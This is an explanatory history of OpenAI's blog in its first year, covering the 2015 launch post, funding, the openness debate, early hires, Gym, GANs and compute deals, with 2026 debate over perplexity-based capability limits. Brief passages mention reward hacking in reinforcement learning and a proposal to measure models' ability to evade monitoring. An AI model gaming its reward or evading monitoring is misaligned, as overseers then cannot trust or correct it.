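# OpenAI's blog in its first year, December 2015 to December 2016

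## The launch announcement and the first hires

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. Its founders announced it in a blog post on 11 December 2015, and for the next year the blog was the laboratory's main public account of its aims and work. Staff used it to introduce new colleagues, release software, explain research to newcomers and report on events. An October 2022 Internet Archive copy of the blog's index lists sixteen posts from "Introducing OpenAI" to "Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild", published on 21 December 2016.

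The pages now online differ somewhat from those of 2016. OpenAI's current feed mixes the sixteen posts with notices of research papers, such as one dated 15 November 2016 on "count-based exploration". The 2022 blog index has no such notices, and the site then had a separate research section, so OpenAI probably merged them into the feed later. (OpenAI could also have deleted a post before 2022, in which case the index would not list it.) The posts have changed too. *Team++*, a list of new staff from 31 March 2016, now carries an illustration credited to DALL·E, an image generator that OpenAI first showed in January 2021.

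In the same post OpenAI gave a one-line answer to people who kept asking what it was working on: "We're currently focused on unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning." Both are kinds of machine learning, in which a program learns a task from data instead of following handwritten rules. Most of the field's recent progress had come from deep learning. A deep network passes its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through many layers of simple arithmetic, and millions of adjustable numbers called weights determine the output. Training means running an example through the network, measuring the error in the output, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeating. In supervised learning each example comes with the right answer, usually supplied by a person, such as the label "dog" for a photograph of a dog. In unsupervised learning the network gets no labels and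 has to learn the structure of the data, for instance by learning to produce new pictures that resemble the ones in its training set. Researchers wanted this to work because labeling takes people time, while unlabeled pictures, sound and text are plentiful.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error in an environment, which might be a video game, a robot's surroundings or a website. At each step *t*, the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, such as the current screen, and picks an action *a*ₜ, such as a joystick move. The environment then changes and returns the next observation and a reward *r*ₜ, a number that a reward function computes from what happened (perhaps points scored). Training alters the agent so that the total reward, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …, tends to grow. No one tells the agent which action was right, and a reward can arrive long after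 the action that led to it. The agent therefore has to explore, and the training method has to determine which of many earlier actions contributed to the reward.

### "Introducing OpenAI"

Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher from Google, signed the launch post together with "the OpenAI team". OpenAI (2015) aimed to advance "digital intelligence" in whatever way would most benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Brockman and Sutskever gave two reasons for choosing a nonprofit. Researchers without financial obligations could concentrate on doing good, and once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". By the second argument, OpenAI could play this role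 only if it was among the leading institutions, so good motives would not be enough if it fell behind Google.

Brockman and Sutskever based their view of human-level AI on a short history of the field. Researchers had once expected that a program able to play chess would reveal how general intelligence works, but they ended up with a way of searching through huge numbers of moves, which was little help with anything else. Deep learning then surprised people because the same technique worked on images, speech and translation. Brockman and Sutskever expected researchers to keep "whittling away" at the limits of AI systems until, in the extreme case, the systems matched people at virtually every intellectual task, but they declined to guess when. They thought the possible benefit and the possible damage equally hard to fathom, but they described no research on preventing the damage. MIT Technology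 Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), written after a week at the field's main conference, considered the worry premature because "even toddler-like levels of intelligence" would take much more than deep learning.

The promises about sharing were weaker than many people remember. OpenAI would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share its patents, "if any", with the world. It would also collaborate freely with other institutions and expected to work with companies to put new technology to use. Only the promise about patents committed OpenAI to releasing anything. Reporters described a firmer pledge. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, wrote that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available, and GOOD, a magazine, called the venture "open-source"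 and "public-domain". Higginbotham also wanted the venture to include people from Washington and activists who thought that software had already been unfair to their communities.

Nearly everyone named in the post was an engineer, scientist or investor. Besides Brockman and Sutskever, it listed seven founding members: Andrej Karpathy, John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba, Durk Kingma, Vicki Cheung, Pamela Vagata and Trevor Blackwell. The five advisors included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist. The co-chairs were Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator.

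The founders wrote the post partly to recruit. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI*, which summarizes emails disclosed in later litigation, Musk told Altman on 8 December that the opening summary mattered for attracting talent because everyone would quote it. Altman admitted in his redraft that OpenAI would pay less than other employers. The published version doesn't mention pay but keeps the appeal to mission. In it, the founders describe the work as difficult and the outcome as uncertain, and write, "we hope this is what matters most to the best in the field". On launch day, Altman told Musk that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was preparing massive counteroffers to the new staff, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

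### The billion dollars and the nonprofit

The post ended by naming OpenAI's funders: Altman, Brockman, Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys, and Y Combinator's research arm. Together they had "committed $1 billion", of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. Some press reports described the money as already given; Higginbotham wrote of "the $1 billion donated".

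Donors gave far less than the announced $1 billion. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the nonprofit received under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else, for a total of about $135 million, or a seventh of the announced sum. OpenAI published these figures while defending a lawsuit brought by Musk, so they deserve some caution, but they are consistent with the $38 million that OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives for Musk's contribution. According to the same OpenAI post, Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk wrote to them that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless", suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment, and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." On this evidence, the $1 billion figure depended heavily on Musk's promise to cover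 any shortfall. By OpenAI's account, Musk withheld funding in late 2017 during a quarrel over control, and Hoffman covered salaries.

The nonprofit structure had also been discussed privately before the launch. Altman first proposed the project to Musk in a message of 25 May 2015, which Internal Tech Emails reproduced in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project" whose technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit" and whose staff would receive startup-like pay if it worked. In an email of 20 November, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Musk objected that combining a nonprofit salary with Y Combinator stock would muddy people's incentives. He thought it "probably better to have a standard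 C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary company with shareholders). Three weeks later, OpenAI wrote in its launch post, "we believe the goal and the structure are right".

That structure lasted a little over three years. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders decided they would need billions of dollars for computing, and in March 2019 they set up a company with capped investor returns inside the nonprofit. A second restructuring, in October 2025, left the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in control of a for-profit business, OpenAI Group. Musk had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He wanted the conversion undone and both men removed, Capital Brief reported. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict. Fortune (2026) noted that the jury did not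 rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). The restructuring stands for now, and no court has decided whether the launch promises were legally binding.

### The missing word

In the December 2015 launch post, OpenAI wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version on openai.com in June 2026 ends with "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". This change removes safety as a limit on how widely AI should be distributed, leaving only feasibility.

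The evidence for the longer wording is good. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the whole text on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. *Introducing OpenAI* (Durusau, 2015), a personal blog post, copied it from the web page at 11:55 that night. Popular Science's *New 'OpenAI' Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* also quoted the sentence with "safely", moments after it went up. MIT Technology Review, on 12 December, and the BBC's *Tech giants pledge $1bn for 'altruistic AI' venture, OpenAI* quoted it with "safely" too.

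Dating the change is harder. The earliest trace of the shorter wording is in the GOOD article, which refers to the launch as "last Friday" and so was written within about a week of it. If that quotation is exact, OpenAI edited the sentence almost at once. But the magazine also changed "AI" to "A.I." inside the quotation marks, so a copy editor could easily have shortened "as is possible safely" to "as possible" too. The sentence did change in quotation elsewhere, as a 2018 copy of Wikipedia's *OpenAI* article has the short form but cites the BBC report, which has the long one. The word "safely" was certainly on the page on 12 December 2015 and had gone by June 2026. OpenAI made other small edits to the page, including changing a Twitter handle and removing an email address, but no record of its reasons for removing "safely" has come to light.

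People sometimes confuse this edit with a change made about a decade later to the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) compared with those of other years, OpenAI described its mission as helping the world "build safe AI technology" and spreading the benefits as widely as possible. A later version was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, no longer included "safely".

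### The dispute over openness

People disagreed from the first week about whether anyone should spread AI widely. The founders argued for doing so in an interview that the journalist Steven Levy published on launch day. Musk admitted that people trying to build friendly AI might create what they feared, but he thought the best defense was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no person or small group would have a monopoly on its power. Altman argued that secrecy has rarely kept a technology safe, and that if there were only one AI, someone would have to choose whether Google, the American government or the Chinese government owned it. He said he was not completely certain. Their reasoning assumes that many AIs of roughly equal strength would hold each other in check, much as a large population of ordinary people copes with its criminals.

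Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to bring these risks to public attention, replied in *Wired* in April 2016 that if a button "could do bad things to the world", you do not want to give it to everyone. He was less hostile to openness in a fuller paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, where he expected it to do mostly good in the short term. He worried about the period just before advanced AI arrives. If everyone shares code and scientific results, the leading developer has rivals close behind and may lose the race if it takes time for precautions.

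The blogger Scott Alexander made a related argument on 17 December 2015 in an essay titled *Should AI Be Open?* If a careful team needs another year to make its system safe but its designs are public, a careless team can run them immediately, so the least cautious people decide when the system is first used. Alexander granted that the founders' plan makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, since the danger then is that one owner grows too powerful. But if AI can go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it (a "hard takeoff"), the first system to do so has no equals, and the balance that Musk and Altman relied on never forms. The disagreement depends on how fast AI improves and how easy it is to control, and in 2015 neither side had much evidence for its assumptions.

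Musk and Sutskever took the objection more seriously in private than the launch interview suggests. On 2 January 2016, Sutskever emailed Musk about Alexander's essay, writing that it would make sense to be less open "as we get closer to building AI". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had never expected it to give everything away.

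The founders only partly misled the public. They had discussed withholding technology before the launch, and the idea soon became public. In the November 2015 emails, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Within weeks of the launch, Karpathy told an interviewer that OpenAI was not obliged to share everything, and in January 2016 Brockman wrote that only the mission was fixed and openness was a tactic. In March, Brockman drafted a reply to *Wired* saying that OpenAI might eventually withhold dangerous technology, and Musk approved it. By October, Altman had told *The New Yorker*, in a remark that Wikipedia quotes, "we don't plan to release all of our source code".

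However, Altman told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, which was a stronger commitment than any in the launch post. OpenAI's 2016 tax filing, as reproduced by Willison, also includes the line "we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". A reader who followed the interviews closely could have learned that openness had conditions, but it came out only eight years later that openness was also a hiring strategy with a likely end date.

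### Who joined

OpenAI focused mainly on hiring in its first months. It started work in January 2016 with nine researchers. On 19 February Musk wrote to Sutskever that OpenAI needed to achieve something significant within six to nine months, enough for "key talent around the world to sit up and take notice". Sutskever replied, in the emails that OpenAI released, that the field lacked "key ideas", that top people produce them, and that big computer clusters were well worth having but less important. The unsolved problems he listed included unsupervised learning and transfer learning, which means using what a system has learned on some tasks to learn a new one faster. These emails are consistent with OpenAI's public account and with its first hires.

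The four permanent hires in *Team++* all worked on methods for learning from unlabeled data. Ian Goodfellow had invented the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce realistic data by training against a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real data. Alec Radford had built DCGAN, a version that could generate large, coherent images. Yura Burda and Tim Salimans specialized in variational methods, which train a model through an approximation when the exact calculation is impractical. In February, Goodfellow had been one of two candidates weighing OpenAI's lower salary against other offers, and Musk had urged Brockman to pay more. Seven visitors, mostly students, also joined for the summer. They included Peter Chen, Rocky Duan and Rein Houthooft, who worked on reinforcement learning, and Jonathan Ho, who was developing a way for machines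 to learn by imitation and had earlier taught robots to tie knots.

In April, OpenAI announced that Abbeel, a robotics researcher, was taking leave from Berkeley to work full-time on combining unsupervised learning with RL. He and his new colleagues hoped this would get around basic limitations of the RL algorithms of the day. OpenAI announced in the same blog post that Shivon Zilis, a partner at the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, was becoming an advisor.

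Brockman introduced a more mixed group in *Team update* on 25 May. Marcin Andrychowicz had three gold medals from the International Olympiad in Informatics, the world programming championship for school students, and Rafał Józefowicz had also started out in competitive programming before building a record-setting language model. Prafulla Dhariwal, still an undergraduate at MIT, had olympiad gold medals in mathematics, physics and astronomy. The engineers were Jonas Schneider, who had done much of the work on OpenAI Gym, the laboratory's first software release, and Jie Tang, who had led the team behind Dropbox's file syncing. Ludwig Pettersson, Stripe's former creative director, also joined, as did Paul Christiano, a Berkeley doctoral student who had won prizes in theoretical computer science and written extensively about AI safety.

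In August OpenAI hired Dario Amodei from Google Brain. He had helped build a leading speech-recognition system and co-written a paper on accidents in machine learning. Scott Gray came from the chip startup Nervana, where he wrote very fast low-level code for running neural networks on graphics processors. Filip Wolski, another olympiad winner, had most recently worked in high-frequency trading. Jack Clark, a journalist who had covered AI for Bloomberg, became director of strategy and communications, a job that included policy. The temporary arrivals included Igor Mordatch, who studied how simulated bodies learn to move, and Taco Cohen, who designed networks that exploit symmetry in images.

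Christiano and Amodei were the only two people whose introductions in the 2016 posts mentioned safety work. Both had attended the dinner in the summer of 2015 where Altman first gathered people to discuss starting a laboratory.

OpenAI had 45 staff by 30 January 2017, when it published *Team update*. The post welcomed fifteen more people, and engineers outnumbered the scientists. Bob McGrew had run engineering and product management at the data company Palantir and now worked on robotics. Christopher Berner had scaled a database system at Facebook to hundreds of petabytes. Jakub Pachocki, an optimization theorist, had won Google's programming contest. Seven former interns had also become full-time employees, including Chen, Duan, Ho, Dhariwal and Christiano.

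## Gym, generative models and the four technical goals

Between late April and late June 2016, OpenAI released its first software, Gym, published several research papers and described what it planned to build. Gym was for reinforcement learning and most of the June papers were about unsupervised learning, the two interests OpenAI had announced in March.

### OpenAI Gym

OpenAI released Gym, a free toolkit for RL researchers, on 27 April 2016. In the launch post, OpenAI said two problems were slowing the field. The first was a shortage of good benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing methods. Supervised learning had ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. The closest equivalent in RL would be a large and varied collection of environments, but the existing open-source collections had too little variety and were often hard to install. The second problem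 was that researchers often reported results on slightly different versions of the same task. A small change to the reward function or the allowed actions can make a task far easier, so a higher score didn't necessarily mean a better method.

Every environment in Gym has the same interface, built on two commands. The researcher's program first calls `reset`, which puts the environment in a random starting state and returns the first observation. The agent chooses an action, and the program passes it to `step`, which returns the next observation, the reward, a flag showing whether the episode has ended, and some extra information. The program keeps calling `step` until the episode ends, then calls `reset` to begin another. In CartPole, a small textbook task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. Each observation is four numbers (the cart's position and speed,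 and the pole's angle and rotation speed), and the agent earns one point for every step before the pole falls.

Brockman, Cheung and colleagues explained in *OpenAI Gym* (2016) why they had standardized the environment and left the agent to the user. Some algorithms learn after every step, while others collect a batch of experience first, and a fixed format for agents would have suited only one kind. They also wanted researchers to report how quickly an agent learned as well as its final performance. Anyone with enough computers can raise a final score, so comparing only final scores would reflect computing resources rather than the quality of the methods. They suggested counting the episodes an agent needs to reach a threshold, such as 90% of what a very heavily trained agent can achieve.

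The environments in the first release included Atari games, Go on small and full-sized boards against a program called Pachi, simulated robots that had to learn to move, and textbook problems like CartPole. Others were algorithmic tasks, such as adding long numbers or reversing a sequence. These are trivial for an ordinary program, but the agent had to learn the procedure from examples alone. The robots ran on MuJoCo, a proprietary physics simulator, so part of the free toolkit depended on a license from another company.

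Gym's environments had version numbers so that researchers could compare results on the same task. If OpenAI changed how an environment worked, it would raise the number and treat the new version as a separate task. For example, CartPole-v0 stops after 200 steps and CartPole-v1 after 500, so the maximum score in v0 is only 40% of the maximum in v1.

Users could upload their results to a website, but OpenAI decided against traditional leaderboards because it cared about how general a technique was, and people can tune a program by hand to do well on one task. Contests in supervised learning guard against this by hiding the test data. Gym had no hidden test, and running everyone's code on unseen environments would have cost too much. OpenAI instead asked users to submit a written description and a link to their code, so that others could reproduce the result and judge whether the method had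 been fitted to the task. The site still had "scoreboards" for each environment, and OpenAI kept a curated list of contributions it found informative, which it hoped to hand over to the community.

Gym became the standard interface for RL research, according to *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper about its successor. OpenAI had hoped to add proper support for several agents acting in one environment, but *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022) described that support as still pending six years later. Outside developers took over maintenance in 2021, and the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit, now maintains the successor, Gymnasium.

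### Generative models

A generative model learns to produce new data resembling the data it was trained on. In *Generative models*, published on 16 June, OpenAI explained that it cared about these models because a program that can produce convincing photographs must have learned a good deal about what the world looks like. The post introduced four new projects and a fifth as a "bonus", but most of it explained how such models work.

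Its main example was the GAN, Goodfellow's method of training two networks against each other. The generator, *G*, turns a random code *z* into an image *G*(*z*). The discriminator, *D*, takes an image and estimates the probability that it is real. In the post's example, the generator starts with random weights and turns 200 codes, each a list of 100 random numbers, into 200 images that at first look like noise. The discriminator then receives these images mixed with 200 real ones. Training adjusts its weights so that its estimates move toward 1 for the real images and toward 0 for the generated ones.

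The generator has no right answers to copy, so it learns from the discriminator's estimates. A procedure called backpropagation works backward through both networks and calculates how a small change to each of the generator's weights would alter those estimates. Training then nudges the weights in whatever direction makes the 200 images look slightly more real to the discriminator. The whole step repeats with new codes and new photographs, many thousands of times. Both networks are fighting over one quantity:

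*V* = average of log *D*(*x*) over real images *x* + average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) over random codes *z*

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise *V* and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives every real image 0.9 and every fake 0.1, *V* is about −0.21, close to its maximum of zero. If the fakes become so good that the discriminator can do no better than give every image 0.5, *V* falls to about −1.39. In theory, training ends there, with the generator reproducing the true distribution of images exactly.

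In practice the game often doesn't settle. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) illustrated the difficulty with a game in which one player chooses *x* to make *xy* small and the other chooses *y* to make it large. The game balances when *x* and *y* are both zero, but if each player keeps taking small steps in its own best direction, they circle that point and never reach it. A GAN can also collapse, so that the generator produces nearly the same picture from every code. An ordinary discriminator can't detect the repetition because it judges images one at a time. Salimans and colleagues made it easy to detect by letting the discriminator compare the images in a batch.

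OpenAI compared GANs with two other kinds of generative model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has one network that estimates which codes could have produced a given image and another that rebuilds the image from a code. Calculating the exact probability of an image would mean adding up the contributions of every possible code, so training maximizes a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability. VAEs are convenient for probabilistic reasoning, but their pictures came out slightly blurry. Autoregressive models produce an image one pixel at a time and predict each pixel from those above it and to its left. The probability of the whole image is then the product of all these predictions:

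*p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × *p*(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂) × …

Autoregressive models trained stably and had the best likelihood scores at the time, but they generated images slowly because they had to predict pixels in order, and a 256-by-256 image has 65,536 of them. GANs made the sharpest images but were the hardest to train.

The post argued that training a generative model should produce understanding because the model has to compress its data. ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels with three one-byte color values per pixel, take up about 236 gigabytes, which OpenAI rounded down to 200. A typical model had around 100 million weights, which OpenAI counted as 100 megabytes. That assumes one byte per weight, but researchers at the time usually used four, which gives 400 megabytes. The ratio of data to model is then about 590 to 1, rather than the 2,000 to 1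 implied by OpenAI's figures. Either way, the model is much too small to memorize the pictures, so it has to find regularities in them, starting with the fact that neighboring pixels tend to have similar colors and perhaps ending with objects and backgrounds.

Small size alone doesn't guarantee this, however, because a GAN that has collapsed to producing one excellent picture of a dog is also much smaller than its dataset. The argument is much tighter for models that assign probabilities to data. A picture with probability *p* can in principle be stored in about −log₂ *p* bits, so better prediction is the same thing as better compression. An autoregressive model gives this probability directly and a VAE gives a bound on it, but a GAN gives neither.

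### The June projects

The results for improved GANs were good, though the post showed them at their best. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny color photographs, paid online workers misjudged whether an image was real or generated 21.3% of the time, compared with the 50% error rate expected from guessing. Salimans and colleagues reported that they could tell the difference more than 95% of the time, and that the workers may have been unfamiliar with the pictures or not very motivated. On ImageNet, the larger generated pictures had recognizable fur, eyes and noses, but the animals' anatomy was wrong.

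"Improved Techniques for Training GANs" also used GANs to learn from very few labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the discriminator had to sort images into eleven classes, the ten digits and "generated". It could also learn from unlabeled digits, because each had to belong to one of the ten real classes. With ten labeled examples of each digit, ten networks voting together reached 99.14% accuracy, close to what supervised methods managed with all 60,000 labels. They made 86 errors on 10,000 test images, compared with 93 for a single network. With two labels per digit, a single network made 1,677 errors on average, far more than some rival methods. Generating convincing images and classifying images well were less closely connected than the talk of understanding suggests. The technique that made the best classifier produced ugly digits, while the one that made convincing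 digits "does not work at all" for training the classifier.

Kingma and Salimans improved VAEs with a method called inverse autoregressive flow. Most VAEs made the crude approximation that the numbers in an image's code were independent of each other. Earlier attempts to let each number depend on the ones before it had to calculate them in sequence. The new method starts with a complete set of independent numbers and repeatedly transforms them. Each round depends only on numbers from the previous round, so a computer can do the whole round in parallel.

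In an ordinary GAN, the code has no particular organization, so changing one number may alter the whole picture in ways that are hard to describe. Peter Chen and colleagues built InfoGAN, which adds a training term that rewards a strong statistical link between a few chosen code numbers and the image. When they trained it on unlabeled 3D faces, one number came to control which way the face pointed, and others its elevation, lighting and width.

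The last two projects applied generative models to RL. An agent that gets no reward until it has done something difficult may act at random for a very long time. Houthooft and colleagues' method, VIME, has the agent learn a model of its environment and gives it a bonus for experiences that change that model the most. With VIME, simulated robots learned to move in tasks where the ordinary reward was very rare. Ho's project removed the reward function. He treated the agent as the generator in a GAN and trained a discriminator to distinguish its behavior from an expert's recorded demonstrations. The agent improved by becoming harder to tell apart from the expert. OpenAI noted that designing a reward function can take a lot of trial and error, and it returned to this problem in its December post on reward hacking.

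OpenAI predicted in the post that generative models would eventually produce entirely plausible images and videos, make art on demand and follow photo-editing commands like "make my smile wider". All of this came true, but mostly without GANs. OpenAI's first DALL·E was autoregressive, and many later image generators used diffusion, which trains a network to remove noise from a picture in small steps. Ho was the lead author of a 2020 paper that made diffusion competitive.

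### The technical goals

Four days later, Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Musk signed a short post called "OpenAI technical goals". In it, OpenAI (2016) described its mission as building safe AI and ensuring that "AI's benefits are as widely and evenly distributed as possible". In the launch post, OpenAI had written about distributing AI itself. The June wording is compatible with keeping a system private and sharing what it produces, which was how Sutskever had explained the word "Open" to Musk in January.

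The first goal was to measure progress. OpenAI proposed a "living metric" of how well an agent achieves "its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments". The test would consist of many Gym environments, including games, robotics and language tasks, with a shared format for observations and actions so that a single agent could attempt them all. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined intelligence in nearly the same terms in 2007, but their definition didn't mention a user. OpenAI took a step toward the common format with Universe in December, but it seems never to have published a score on the finished metric.

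OpenAI also wanted a robot that could do basic housework, and planned to buy the machine and supply the learning algorithms. Vanian (2016), in *Elon Musk May Have A Robot Up His Sleeve*, reported that evening that OpenAI was designing an "off-the-shelf" robot for others to manufacture, nearly the opposite of what the post said. The robotics team's best-known result was a robotic hand that solved a Rubik's Cube in October 2019, although it succeeded only about a fifth of the time on the hardest scrambles. Zaremba disclosed in 2021 that OpenAI had closed the team, and he blamed a shortage of training data. OpenAI later began hiring for robotics again, but it never produced the household robot it had planned in 2016.

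The language goal turned out far better. OpenAI wanted an agent that could carry out a complex task described in words and ask for clarification when the request was ambiguous. No promising algorithms existed for holding a conversation or fully understanding a document, and the signatories expected to need new "learning algorithms and paradigms". The generative-models post already contained much of the answer. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that one of its units had come to track whether a review was favorable. GPT, an autoregressive model of text built on the transformer, a network design from Google, followed in June 2018. OpenAI went on to make larger versions and used RL, with people's ratings as the source of reward, to turn the text predictor into an assistant, ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

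The games goal was to build a single agent that could solve any game in the initial metric. OpenAI instead became famous for playing one game, Dota 2, a complicated team battle game. In April 2019 its system OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in matches with a restricted choice of characters. This was a major success for reinforcement learning, but the system didn't meet the goal as written because it couldn't play any other game.

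In the post, OpenAI also said it was working "to solidify our organization's governance structure" and would share its thoughts later that year. It seems not to have done so in 2016, and none of that year's remaining blog posts is about governance. The closest it came was in October, when Altman told *The New Yorker* of a plan to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governing board. OpenAI never created that board. The charter it published in April 2018 set out principles for its conduct but did not describe who would control the organization or how.

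### Two ways to measure intelligence

OpenAI returned to the question of a metric ten years later, with a very different answer. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on 22 November that AI companies compare their models by perplexity. He had been among the recruits announced in January 2017 and was now chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it hasn't seen, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

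perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*(next token | all earlier tokens))

A model that always split its probability equally among four tokens would have a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, on a sample of its own internal code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT. If that is a natural logarithm, the model's perplexity was about 2.7. Pachocki described the process as "training a compressor", so the argument OpenAI had made about photographs in 2016 now supported its measure of intelligence in general.

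The purpose had also changed. In 2016 OpenAI wanted a metric to guide its own research. Pachocki wanted one that companies could use to set common limits, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November and called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) noted that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies obeyed it.

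Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but he objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures only the unsupervised half of the interests OpenAI stated in March 2016. A limit based on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3, a model trained heavily with reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

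Kaplan also objected that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more RL, which he thought more likely to produce unintended behavior. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) added, from Anthropic's reply, that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

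The 2016 metric would have avoided the GPT-4.5 problem, at least in principle, because it tested what a finished agent could do for its user. But OpenAI planned to keep changing the set of environments, so scores from different years would not have been comparable, a problem that Gym solved with version numbers. Perplexity on a fixed text is easier for one company to track over time. Comparing companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) pointed out. The same blog noted that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which its models improved greatly through later stages of training.

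Kaplan wanted companies to track loss together with the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much the models speed up AI research. Measuring finished models is close to what OpenAI had planned in 2016, but that plan did not include a test of whether an agent could hide what it was doing.

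## Computing power and Universe

In June 2016, OpenAI proposed testing a single agent on a wide range of tasks, which takes a lot of computing power and many tasks. In August it described how it ran its experiments, and in November it announced that it would move most of its large experiments to Microsoft's cloud. In December it released Universe, software for turning ordinary games and websites into training environments.

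### From one processor to 1,600

Researchers train neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs) because these chips do many simple calculations at once. In *Infrastructure for deep learning* (29 August 2016), Cheung, Schneider, Sutskever and Brockman explained how a project's need for GPUs grows. A researcher first tries an idea on a small problem, ideally getting a result within an hour, and studies how the model fails. If the idea looks promising, the researcher trains a larger model on more data, which can occupy many GPUs for days.

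The blog's example was the June work on GANs. Salimans's quick experiments produced almost the best small images the team had seen. Goodfellow then enlarged the model for ImageNet and spread it over several GPUs. Each run took many days, so he logged every result meticulously. The images were good but fell short of the team's hopes, and the team had not worked out why.

Demand for computing therefore came in bursts. Over a few weeks, one experiment grew from a single Titan X, a high-end gaming GPU, to 60 of them and then to nearly 1,600 GPUs rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). OpenAI had its own servers, but if it had bought enough for its largest experiment, most would have sat idle the rest of the time.

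Along with the post, OpenAI released kubernetes-ec2-autoscaler, the tool it used to rent machines only when it needed them. It worked with Kubernetes, a free program that assigns jobs to the computers in a cluster. Amazon's own scaling system added machines a few at a time until the shortage ended. OpenAI's tool calculated how many processors and how much memory the waiting jobs needed, then ordered all the machines at once. When there were too many machines, it cleared the spare ones of work before shutting them down, so that no one lost a running job. If one Amazon region ran out of machines, the tool tried another. OpenAI still relied on it in June 2018, when the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees Kubernetes, published a case study. By then one of OpenAI's clusters had more than 2,500 machines.

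### The agreement with Microsoft

In the August post, OpenAI thanked Amazon, which had "generously agreed to donate" a large amount of computing, but the arrangement was closer to a steep discount. According to a Microsoft slide deck from that month, which GeekWire found among documents from Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI was getting $50 million of Amazon computing for a commitment of $10 million. The contract was due for renewal in September, and OpenAI was already preparing to leave. In late August, Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. He complained that Amazon had been difficult about terms, "especially on marketing commits", and that its technology wasn't that good either.

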